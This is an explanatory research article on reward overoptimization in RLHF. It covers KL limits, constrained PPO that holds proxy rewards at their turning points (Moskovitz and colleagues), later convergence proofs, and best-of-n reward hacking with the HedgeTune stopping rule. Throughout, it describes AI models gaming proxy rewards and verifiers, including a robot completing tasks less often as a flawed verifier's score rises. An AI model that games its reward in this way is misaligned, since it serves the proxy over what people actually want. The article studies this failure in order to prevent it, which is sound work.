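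If the proxy overrates answer a, both methods reduce the true reward from the start, so the best time to stop is before training begins. The illustration also includes a more restricted kind of optimization, a stand-in for changing a model's prompt, which can only shift probability along one fixed direction. The true reward still fell to 0.042 while the proxy reached 0.870. The resulting policy is only 0.44 nats from the reference policy, closer than the 0.64 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-4. Even a policy that always gives answer a, with a true reward of zero, is only 0.69 nats away. A KL budget of 10 nats would therefore not prevent this failure.

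The equal-weight angle is similar for the two proxies, at 69 degrees for the one that overrates rare answers and 73 degrees for the other. However, their correlations with the true reward under the reference policy are 0.93 and −0.43. In KL-penalized training, the true reward initially changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the proxy under the reference policy, so the sign of the correlation determines whether the true reward first rises or falls. A developer who has true scores for a sample of ordinary answers could use this correlation to detect the second proxy's error before training. The same check would miss the first proxy's errors on rare answers, which is why the bound also needs a limit on χ².

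The correlation also has a weakness when a model answers many prompts, because it includes differences between prompts that no policy can change. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and both rewards add 3 points on easy prompts and subtract 3 on hard ones. Each prompt has two equally likely answers. The proxy adds a point to one answer and subtracts a point from the other, while the true reward does the reverse. The correlation is 0.8, even though the proxy ranks the two answers to every prompt in the wrong order.

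The bound still holds in this case, but it never guarantees an improvement, because the proxy can gain at most 0.32 standard deviations per unit of √χ², which is below the threshold of 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8. The bound can also be useless for a good proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a process in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Their examples also include states where the policy's choices don't affect the reward.

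Karwowski and colleagues remove these differences with a projection before measuring the angle. Developers can do the same for single answers by subtracting from each reward its average for the prompt under the reference policy before calculating r. In the example with easy and hard prompts, this changes the correlation from 0.8 to −1.

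## How does constrained training hold each reward at its turning point?

The stopping rules so far look for one moment to stop, which doesn't suit a proxy that adds up several scores with fixed weights.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a language model to write the next line of a conversation and scored each line in two ways. The METEOR score measures how closely the line's wording matches the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question", and 0 otherwise. They set the turning points at average scores of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

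Suppose that intent reaches its turning point of 0.48 after 50,000 training steps, while METEOR is still at 0.19. By the time METEOR reaches its own turning point of 0.23, after 100,000 steps, intent has risen to 0.53. (These timings are invented.) Stopping at 50,000 steps gives up useful gains in METEOR, but stopping at 100,000 overshoots on intent. Other weights could make both scores reach their turning points together, but only for one length of training. The total also hides which component has changed, and components can conflict. For example, refusing a request may raise a safety score but lower a helpfulness score.

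Moskovitz and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training instead of fixing them.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and transitions, but several rewards. One is the task reward, which the policy should maximize. Each of the others has a target b_i. Write J_i(π) for the return of policy π under reward i. The problem is to

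maximize J_task(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, N.

A constraint can also be a ceiling (≤) or an exact target (=). Each return is the dot product of a reward vector and the occupancy measure, so each constraint makes a flat cut through the polytope. The best policy may lie on a cut instead of at one of the original corners, in which case it must choose some actions at random.

The standard way to solve this problem is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier μ_i and combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

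L(π, μ) = J_task(π) + Σ_i μ_i (J_i(π) − b_i).

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it, keeping every multiplier nonnegative. If the policy falls below a floor, the bracket is negative, so raising μ_i lowers L and increases the penalty for the shortfall. If the policy exceeds the floor, μ_i falls towards zero. The process is in equilibrium at a saddle point, where no change of policy can raise L and no change of multipliers can lower it. The policy at that point solves the constrained problem.

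*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The task reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The constraint reward is −0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and its average must be at least 0, so the model may give the first answer at most 30% of the time.

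With a multiplier of μ, the combined scores for the two answers are 1 − 0.7μ and 0.3μ. If μ is below 1, the best policy always gives the first answer, which breaks the constraint, and if μ is above 1, it never gives that answer. When μ is exactly 1, the two scores are equal, so every policy scores the same. No fixed multiplier therefore singles out the 30% policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one could find the right multipliers and then train on a fixed weighted sum.

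A KL penalty removes the tie. Li and colleagues use a reference policy that gives the first answer 30% of the time, and multiply the KL divergence by 0.05. The best policy at μ = 1 is then exactly the reference policy, but small changes in μ shift it sharply. The first answer's share rises to 76% at μ = 0.9 and falls to 5% at μ = 1.1.

### One training cycle

Moskovitz and colleagues update the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. One cycle goes as follows:

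1. Sample some conversations and have the model write a reply to each.
2. For every reward, estimate each token's advantage, which is how much more reward followed that token than the model usually gets from that point.
3. Add up the advantages using the current weights, and make tokens with a positive total more likely.
4. Compare each component's average score with its target, and move its multiplier in proportion to the shortfall: new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (b_i − J_i).

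The program repeats steps 3 and 4 on small batches before it collects new replies. A standard run had 100 cycles.

For an exact target, the multiplier can also be negative and is written ξ instead of μ. The table shows the intent score over five invented cycles, with a target of 0.48, a step size of 5 and both multipliers starting at zero.

| Cycle | Intent score | Target minus score | Multiplier, exact target | Multiplier, floor |
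|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.51 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

After cycle 5, training with an exact target lowers the intent score, while training with a floor only stops raising it. The multiplier for the exact target is a running total of all the differences so far between the target and the score, so it was still positive in cycle 3, when the score had already passed 0.48. This delay can make the score swing around its target.

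### Four ways to use the turning points

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four formulations.

| Method | What training optimizes | How it uses each turning point |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of the components | As a ceiling |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence from the reference policy | As a floor |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence from the reference policy | As an exact target |
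| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the targets | Inside the reward, without multipliers |

The idea behind μ-PPO and ξ-PPO comes from Gao and colleagues, who liken KL divergence to a resource that training uses up. Both methods reach the targets while keeping KL divergence from the reference policy as low as possible. Without the targets, the best policy would be the reference policy itself.

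A floor can let one score rise past its turning point because raising another score also raises it. Suppose a chatbot's replies have an intent score and a wording score, both normally distributed under the reference policy, with a correlation of 0.5. Each is measured in standard deviations above its reference average, and the turning points are 0.5 for intent and 2 for wording. The policy closest to the reference that meets the constraints multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with the weighted sum of its scores. If the weights are w₁ for intent and w₂ for wording, relative to a weight of 1 on the KL divergence, the average intent score becomes w₁ + 0.5w₂ and the average wording score becomes 0.5w₁ + w₂.

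| Method | Weight on intent | Weight on wording | Average intent | Average wording | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 nats |
| ξ-PPO | −0.67 | 2.33 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.17 nats |

Under μ-PPO, raising the wording score to its target also raises the intent score to twice its turning point. This satisfies the floor on intent, so intent gets zero weight and nothing pushes its score back down. ξ-PPO holds intent at 0.5 by giving it a negative weight, but then needs more weight on wording and moves slightly further from the reference policy. Moskovitz and colleagues also observed intent rising past its turning point under μ-PPO in their experiments.

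All-PPO rules out overshooting directly. Its fixed weights matter less than in ordinary training because, if some policy reaches every ceiling at once, that policy is optimal for any positive weights. But the objective pushes each score up while the constraint pushes it down, so near the ceiling the multiplier has to almost cancel the fixed weight. A small error in the multiplier then reverses the direction of training, as in the example with two answers. Moskovitz and colleagues found All-PPO less stable than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO.

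PPO-SAT has no multipliers, so developers again have to choose fixed weights. Its formula, −Σ α_i (R_i − b_i)², works as intended only if R_i is an average over many replies. A single reply has an intent score of 0 or 1, never the target of 0.48. If the program applies the formula to each reply separately, the squared distance from the target is 0.23 for a score of 0 and 0.27 for a score of 1, so the penalty is smallest if the model never matches the intent.

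All-PPO and PPO-SAT also kept the usual KL penalty. Its coefficient rose when the divergence was above a limit and fell when it was below, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary RLHF with an adjustable KL penalty is therefore a form of constrained training with one constraint.

### Keeping the weights within bounds

Noisy scores can make the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through a function that limits it. For floors and ceilings they use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which lies between 0 and 1. For exact targets they use tanh, which lies between −1 and 1. If w_i is the limited weight, the combined advantage of a token is

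(N − Σ_i w_i) A_task + Σ_i w_i A_i.

The weights on the task reward and the components always add up to N, the number of components. If two components have weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the task reward has a weight of 0.9. If the first component overshoots an exact target and its weight falls to −0.3, the task reward's weight rises to 2.1. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the larger weight strengthens the pull back towards the reference policy.

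The limits on the weights can also make a target unreachable. In the example with normally distributed scores, μ-PPO needs twice as much weight on wording as on the KL divergence, and none on intent. But the weight on wording can't exceed 1, and with no weight on intent, the KL divergence has a weight of at least 1. The wording score would therefore stop rising at 1 standard deviation, halfway to its target, unless the developers scaled down the KL reward.

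A weight near its limit also changes slowly, because the published algorithm multiplies each update by the sigmoid's slope. That slope is 0.25 at μ = 0 but 0.018 at μ = 4, so the multiplier moves about 14 times more slowly there. Momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, makes this worse. Moskovitz and colleagues kept momentum low because weights otherwise stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint.

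### The average policy and the last one

If training could adjust occupancy measures directly, a classic result from game theory would apply. With a suitable step size, the occupancy measures and multipliers, each averaged over training, converge to a saddle point. A developer could use the average occupancy measure by saving every policy and choosing one at random for each conversation. Averaging the networks' parameters is not equivalent, and Moskovitz and colleagues note in *ReLOAD* that it doesn't work for deep networks.

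In practice, training adjusts a network's parameters, and the Lagrangian is no longer concave in those parameters. Some algorithms still have guarantees. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ding and colleagues, in which the average policy's shortfall on the objective shrinks like 1/√K after K updates, and its constraint violation shrinks like 1/K^(1/4). Reducing the bound on the violation tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many updates.

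Developers normally release the last policy, which need not converge at all. To see why, let s be a score's distance above its target and m its multiplier, and suppose each update changes them by

s ← s + am and m ← m − as,

where a is the step size. The balance point is s = m = 0. But each update multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + a²), so the pair spirals outwards. If a is 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per update, but it is about 145 times larger after 1,000 updates. Bounded weights prevent endless growth, though not the swings.

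The *ReLOAD* paper shows such swings in a simulated agent that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging several runs made training look smooth because the swings cancelled out. The problem is worst for targets in the middle of a score's range. Turning points are likely to fall there, since a turning point matters only if training could push the score well past it.

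The remedy in that paper, called optimism, replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. The extra term extrapolates the latest change, so the multiplier begins to fall before the score reaches its target. With this correction, the last policy converges in the idealized problem. The researchers also proved that correcting only the policy or only the multipliers is not always enough.

### Reaching the target does not bound regret

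Even with the right turning points and perfect convergence, none of these results limits regret in true reward. In the news app with three kinds of article, steepest ascent on clicks brings learning to its peak at 50 clicks. Other policies also earn 50 clicks:

| Policy | Sensational, in-depth, notices | Clicks | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of steepest ascent | 5, 4, 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Closest to the random policy in KL divergence | 5.8, 3.0, 0.2 | 50 | 20.7 |
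| No in-depth articles | 8.2, 0, 0.8 | 50 | 8.2 |

Without a KL penalty, All-PPO with a ceiling of 50 clicks rates all three policies equally. ξ-PPO selects the second, which is much better than the third but below the peak. A turning point applies only to the training path on which it was measured. With a KL penalty, learning peaks at about 47 clicks, so a target of 50 is too high for ξ-PPO.

A bound on regret would need a further assumption, for example, that the true reward depends only on the component scores. That assumption fails here because learning varies threefold while clicks stay the same.

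### What work from 2025 and 2026 proved

Most later theorems concern safety, where training maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, or maximizes one group's reward while keeping another's above a floor. Some are about learned rewards, the outputs of trained reward models, and others are about latent rewards, the unobserved scores assumed to underlie people's choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the answers' latent rewards. A latent reward is the true reward only if people's choices reflect what they care about.

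*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) notes that methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multipliers often fail to converge. Its own method optimizes the policy again for each setting of the multipliers and approaches the best constrained policy, except for a gap caused by the limits of the network. The method takes the reward models as given.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) bound both the shortfall on the objective and the constraint violation under latent rewards. Both approach zero with enough training rounds and enough preference data covering the relevant answers. However, the theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, and it requires people to label new replies as safe or unsafe during training. In their experiments, they either fixed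 the multiplier or updated it using a learned harm score.

A fixed penalty avoids moving multipliers altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

J_help(π) − λ · max(J_harm(π) − d, 0),

where d is the limit on harm and λ is constant. The best policy that respects the limit pays no penalty, so the policy that maximizes this expression must score at least as well. Any penalty it pays is therefore no larger than its advantage in helpfulness, which can't exceed the range of the helpfulness reward. Dividing that range by λ gives a limit on the violation. (The theorem states the limit as R_max/λ for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but their range is 2R_max, so λ has to be twice as large as stated.) The same penalty could enforce All-PPO's ceilings without any averaging. But the guarantee requires training to find the exact maximum, and the harm score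 comes from a learned classifier.

In February 2026, Li and colleagues proved convergence of the last policy for language models, using optimistic updates and a KL penalty. Let π* and μ* be the solution, and π_t and μ_t the policy and multipliers after t updates. If training can set the probability of every answer directly, then

KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ‖μ* − μ_t‖² ≤ C ρ^(t−1)

for some constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1. If ρ were 0.9, for example, the limit would halve about every seven updates. For a neural network, they proved only that training approaches a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

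The theorem fits μ-PPO better than ξ-PPO. It assumes that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin, but an exact target, which is a floor and a ceiling at the same value, allows no margin. The experiments also differ from the theorem, because Li and colleagues applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and updated the policy with ordinary PPO. The *ReLOAD* result doesn't rule out convergence in this setup, since a KL penalty can stabilize the policy, but the new theorem doesn't guarantee it. All the rewards in the theorem are learned, so the policy could converge while the true reward falls.

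*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) comes closer to the true reward. It estimates two groups' rewards from a fixed set of comparisons they labelled, and maximizes the first group's reward while keeping the second group's above a floor. With a KL penalty, each value of the multiplier on the floor constraint has one best policy, and raising the multiplier never lowers the second group's estimated reward, so training reduces to a search for the right multiplier.

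Let ε be the largest error in the estimate of the second group's reward. With high probability, the policy found after T search steps falls below the floor on that group's latent reward by at most ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. A more cautious version raises the floor by ε before searching, so the resulting policy meets the original floor under the latent reward.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The latent rewards must follow the Bradley–Terry model and be linear in known features of the answers. The algorithm must also compute exact averages over all possible answers, which is rarely feasible for free text. If the assumed form of the rewards is wrong, more data may not remove the error. Latham and Moharrami say that the scores in their language-model experiment "do not measure true latent welfare".

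They point out a further problem with absolute targets. Adding three points to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the average score without changing any preference between those answers. Preferences alone therefore don't determine what a score of 0.48 means, and a turning point measured with one reward model may not apply after developers retrain that model.

Adding a margin is also harder at a turning point than at a safety floor. A developer can raise the floor by ε because extra safety does no harm in this setting. At a turning point, raising the target by ε trains the model into the region where true reward falls, and lowering it gives up some true reward.

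## How were turning points found, and did holding rewards there help?

Constrained training needs a target for each reward before it can start. Moskovitz and colleagues found their targets, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, by measuring a stand-in for the true reward during ten earlier training runs. They then tested whether holding the two rewards at those values worked better than ordinary training.

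The experiment was small. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, with about 35,000 lines for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. A standard run had 128,000 training steps and took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU. Unless stated otherwise, each result below is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

### A true reward chosen to rise and fall

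Human ratings of every model at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used an average of six automatic metrics as the true reward. Three are lexical metrics (BLEU, a standardized version of BLEU called SacreBLEU, and ROUGE-2), which count short word sequences that the model's line shares with the line a person wrote. The other three measure diversity, two by counting different three-word sequences and one by the length of the longest reply. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the range of its values in the ten earlier runs.

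They chose the metrics in this score so that Goodhart's law would hold with both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether the method finds a peak in the true reward and stays there, but not how often METEOR or intent scores mislead developers in practice, or whether people would prefer the resulting dialogue.

The sample outputs show how far the score is from human judgment. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient that an examination is necessary, and the patient's real reply was "Ok, go ahead." One model wrote "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", which is what a doctor would say, and received the highest evaluation score of any model, 0.70. Another asked for the patient's name, then wrote "Moth" twice, and received 0.60.

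### Fitting a surface to ten runs

To find the turning points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained five models on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty. They measured both rewards and the evaluation score 20 times during each run. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both sets of runs, which gave a separate turning point for each reward.

They also looked for the best combination of the two rewards. They plotted each measurement with intent on one axis, METEOR on the other and the evaluation score as the height. Then they fitted a smooth surface to the points and used the intent and METEOR values at its highest point as the targets.

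The surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, and the ten runs supplied about 200 measurements. A polynomial this flexible can produce false peaks where there are few data, so the researchers ignored the parts of the surface with too few measurements nearby, a step they call purely heuristic.

None of the ten runs had reached the surface's highest point, because each had optimized only one reward and the peak required high values of both. The peak was therefore a prediction, and the constrained runs that followed were the first to test it.

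The researchers repeated the fit with 10 and then 5 measurements per run, and the peak stayed in the same region. But 5 per run gives only 50 measurements in total, which is fewer than the number of coefficients in the fit. Many surfaces would then fit the data equally well, so the location of the peak depends partly on the software's method for selecting one.

The method also becomes harder to use as the number of rewards grows. A degree-10 polynomial has 286 coefficients for three rewards and 184,756 for ten. Developers could use a simpler surface, but they would still need enough runs to cover the combinations of rewards that matter.

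### Why separate turning points can mislead

The best pair of targets differed from the two separate turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let x be the rise in the intent score since the start of training and y the rise in the METEOR score, in comparable units. Suppose the true reward is

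10 − (x − 2)² − (y − 2)².

The best combination is x = 2 and y = 2. Suppose training on intent alone raises x by t and changes y by ρt, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The true reward along this path peaks at t = 2(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ²). By symmetry, training on METEOR alone gives the same turning point.

| Correlation ρ | Turning point found for each reward separately | True reward with both rewards held there |
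|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 7.12 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.68 |

If the correlation is positive, training on intent also raises METEOR, which is still too low, so the training looks useful for too long. If the correlation is negative, training on intent lowers METEOR, so it starts to look harmful too soon.

In the experiment, ξ-PPO, which holds each reward at an exact target, scored higher with the joint targets than with the separate ones. This is a good reason to measure rewards together, but it doesn't prove that correlation caused the difference, because the researchers compared targets for only one pair of rewards. Separate and joint turning points can also differ for uncorrelated rewards if the benefit of raising one depends on the level of the other.

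### Did the constraints raise the evaluation score?

The main comparison covered the four methods described earlier and ordinary PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty. Finding the targets had taken ten runs, so the researchers also gave ten tuning runs each to ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT, the two methods that need fixed weights. Each of ordinary PPO's ten runs used a different weighting, and the best weighting gave intent twice the weight of METEOR. Choosing from one run per weighting is noisy, which may have put ordinary PPO at a slight disadvantage.

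μ-PPO, which treats the targets as floors, and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The differences were modest, since the average scores of all five methods lay roughly between 0.58 and 0.70.

All-PPO did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, although it implements the idea of a cap most literally. It kept both rewards below their ceilings on average, but its scores and multipliers swung widely in the example run shown. The researchers think this instability explains its lower score. ξ-PPO's multiplier for METEOR also swung, but with long stable periods.

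Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because they adjusted the weights and the policy together. The experiment can't separate this from the benefit of not training too far. It would have been useful to also test ordinary PPO stopped when its evaluation score peaked, which the researchers did not do. That method also requires measuring the true reward but doesn't need constraints.

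To test whether the targets were set correctly, they ran ξ-PPO with both targets 10% lower (about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR) and 10% higher (about 0.53 and 0.25). Both changes reduced the final evaluation score.

- With the lower targets, the score rose faster at first, because the model reached them sooner and could then start moving back towards the reference policy. But it levelled off at a lower value.
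- With the higher targets, training in effect ignored the KL divergence and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The formula for the weights explains why. If the model can't reach either target, both weights rise towards their limit of 1, and the weight on the KL reward, which is 2 minus their sum, falls towards zero.

These results suggest that the peak estimated from the surface was within about 10% of the true peak, at least when both targets move together. The researchers did not try raising one target while lowering the other. An error of 10% was enough to lose some of the benefit, so a developer would need to know the turning points more accurately than that to get all of it.

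To test longer runs, the researchers trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for 384,000 steps, three times the standard length, with three seeds each and the settings they had chosen for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the standard length. Its METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score dropped too. This run is reported in the ICLR 2024 version of the paper but not in the 2023 preprint by Moskovitz and colleagues. With only three runs, it is hard to tell how common such failures would be, so a developer would still need to monitor a long run.

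### Finding the targets during a single run

Finding the targets takes ten runs and using them takes one more, for a total of about 1.4 million training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the targets within a single run of 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of that total. They used Nelder–Mead search, a standard method for finding a function's peak without calculating its slope.

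For two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of targets, which form a triangle. To test a pair, ξ-PPO trains the model until it reaches those targets, and the program then measures the evaluation score. The triangle moves as follows:

1. Rank the three corners by evaluation score, and find the midpoint between the best two.
2. Reflect the worst corner through that midpoint. If the new point scores better than the second-best corner but not the best, it replaces the worst corner.
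3. If the new point scores better than every corner, also try a point twice as far from the midpoint. Keep the farther point if it beats the old best corner too, and otherwise keep the nearer one.
4. If the reflected point scores no better than the second-best corner, try the point halfway between the midpoint and the worst corner, and keep it if it improves on the worst corner.
5. If that fails as well, move the other two corners halfway towards the best one.

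(The comparisons in the published pseudocode are those for finding a minimum, so a developer who copies it has to reverse the sign of the evaluation score first.)

To illustrate the first few moves with the invented true reward from above, suppose the triangle's corners are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with true rewards of 2, 5 and 5. Reflecting the worst corner gives (1, 1), which scores 8. Because that is the best score so far, the search tries the farther point (1.5, 1.5) and keeps it, since it scores 9.5. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) now tie for worst. Reflecting (1, 0) gives (0.5, 2.5), which scores 7.5 and replaces (1, 0). After six measurements of the true reward, the triangle has moved most of the way to the peak at (2, 2).

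In real training, each measurement also requires the model to reach a new pair of targets, and some pairs are practically impossible, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers made three changes to avoid wasting time:

- The first triangle was close to the reference policy's own scores.
- Each pair of targets could use at most an eighth of the run, or 32,000 steps. If the model hadn't reached the targets by then, the program measured the evaluation score wherever the model was.
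- If the search proposed a pair within 5% of one that the model had already reached, the program reused the old evaluation score.

The number of measurements depends on how quickly the model reaches each pair, but the time limit allows at least eight pairs per run. Reusing old scores saves training and measurements, but it assumes that two policies with similar METEOR and intent scores are about equally good, which may not be true. In the news app, for example, policies that earn the same number of clicks can differ widely in learning.

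The search scored higher than ordinary PPO, even though PPO had used over five times as many training steps, including its tuning runs. The search didn't always find the best targets. One example run found the highest point on the fitted surface, but another settled on a local peak, a pair of targets better than its neighbours but not the best on the surface.

The search can also miss a good policy that it passes on the way to its next targets, because it measures the evaluation score only when it finishes testing a pair. The researchers saw this happen in one run because they had recorded extra evaluation scores for their charts. More frequent measurements would catch such policies, but each one requires more human evaluation if the true reward comes from people. The last pair tested may not be the best, so developers need to save the policy each time they measure it.

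Moskovitz and colleagues warn that their problem may have been unusually easy because the range of achievable targets was small. There was a moderate chance that the first triangle already contained a reasonable pair of targets.

They also tried the search with three rewards, adding BLEU to METEOR and intent. This time ordinary PPO got 15 tuning runs, and then each method got three final runs. The search again scored higher than PPO, using a third of the total training steps. But BLEU was a questionable choice, because BLEU and SacreBLEU together make up a third of the evaluation score. Unless the researchers changed that score for this test, which they don't mention, training on BLEU directly raised part of the true reward. The result shows that the search can handle three targets, but is weaker evidence that it can handle three flawed proxies.

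### A later test with a 7-billion-parameter model

Replications with larger models and several rewards are hard to find. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) develops a related method, which shifts training effort away from rewards that are close to saturation, meaning they have little left to gain. When the setting that controls this shift was raised from 0.75 to 1, average correctness rose from 0.533 to 0.540 and the average reward for length fell from 0.923 to 0.899. The method doesn't test whether holding rewards at their turning points prevents Goodharting, because a reward past its turning point can be far from saturated and do harm as it keeps rising.

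In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested constrained training more directly, as one of five methods they compared with their own. They trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on one proxy reward at a time. The proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 pairs of answers labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

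To find its turning point, they trained ordinary PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and chose the most conservative result. They then used ξ-PPO to hold the proxy reward there. Their large batches meant relatively few updates, and the tanh function made the multiplier respond too slowly, so they clipped the multiplier at −1 and 1 instead.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization. They also found that answer length varied unpredictably under constrained training and was less stable than under the other methods. Their own method achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxies. They show these results in charts of the training runs but don't give numerical scores.

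The gold reward kept changing, which suggests that the policy was also still changing while its proxy score stayed roughly constant. If training had settled on the policy closest to the reference policy, as ξ-PPO intends, the gold reward would have settled too.

Other measurements by Dai and colleagues show why such changes can matter. They split the answers that ordinary PPO produced during training into two groups, according to whether an answer contained any token that would be very unlikely in the proxy's training data. The proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of answers the same way in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the run, when the answers contained no such token, but in only 58% to 62% when they did. Guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore reach the same proxy score with answers that the proxy scores fairly accurately or with answers that it scores poorly. Dai and colleagues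 propose a method that discourages the unlikely tokens directly instead of limiting the score.

This result is serious evidence against relying on a single target, but it does not fully test the original proposal. The main reason for using constraints was to give each component reward its own turning point, which has no advantage when there is only one reward. The change to the multiplier may have affected stability, and the researchers had less reason to tune this method than their own. They also left constrained training out of a separate experiment in which GPT-4o judged the answers instead of the gold model.

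## Can a few measurements of the true reward locate the stopping point?

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs, or a Nelder–Mead search inside one long run, to find their turning points. Developers can use fewer resources by measuring the true reward of a limited number of answers and calculating from those measurements where to stop. This is easiest for best-of-n, because a developer can estimate the effect of every n from a single batch of answers.

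### Does best-of-n have only one peak?

Rank all the answers that the reference policy might give to a prompt by their proxy reward. Let u be an answer's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let r(u) be the true reward of answers at position u. Best-of-n picks an answer at position u with probability density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

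Khalaf and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* contains a theorem about this curve. It says that, as n grows, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem requires a bounded true reward and a selection method with two properties:

- More selection favours higher-ranked answers, so the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u. For best-of-n, going from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the density by (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which does rise.
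- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n also rises with u. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + ln u.

Khalaf and colleagues derive four shapes from the theorem they call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and only one of them is Goodharting. The shape depends on whether r(u) slopes up or down at each end of the ranking.

| Slope of r(u) at the bottom | Slope of r(u) at the top | True reward as n grows |
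|---|---|---|
| Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls throughout |

This classification includes values of n between 0 and 1, which nobody can use. For example, if r(u) = √u − u, the curve peaks at n ≈ 0.7, so true reward falls from n = 1 onwards.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose r(u) = u − u^10 + ½u^1000. This reward is bounded and slopes up at both ends, so under the theorem true reward should rise throughout. In fact it rises to 0.521 at n = 3, falls to 0.121 near n = 140, and then climbs towards 0.5. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about fixed functions to the product of r(u) and 1/n + ln u, which changes with n. A narrower statement holds for best-of-n. The curve f(n) can't cross any level more often than r(u) does, so if r(u) has a single peak,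 f(n) has at most one.

A rule that stops at the first sign of decline would miss the recovery in the table's third shape. On problems with a correct answer, this shape can occur if wrong answers score higher on average but the scores of correct answers are more spread out. Correct answers then get the highest scores, which best-of-n finds only when n is large. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found such cases to be rare with real reward models. Stopping only when the average scores of correct and wrong answers differed by at least 1.0 left 0.4% of problems at risk of this mistake and could still stop 57% of the possible cases of hacking.

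Measured curves can be less regular. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose among N possible actions using a deliberately flawed verifier. On one task, the completion rate fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. On another, it stayed near zero while the predicted reward rose. In one group of tasks, the rate of safe completion dropped from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50 and then partly recovered, but the recovery may be due to chance because each point is based on 50 episodes.

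### Calculating the best n

Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Sample answers from the reference policy, and score each one with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Rank the answers by proxy score to find each one's position u.
3. Find the n that solves ∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0, and round it to a whole number.

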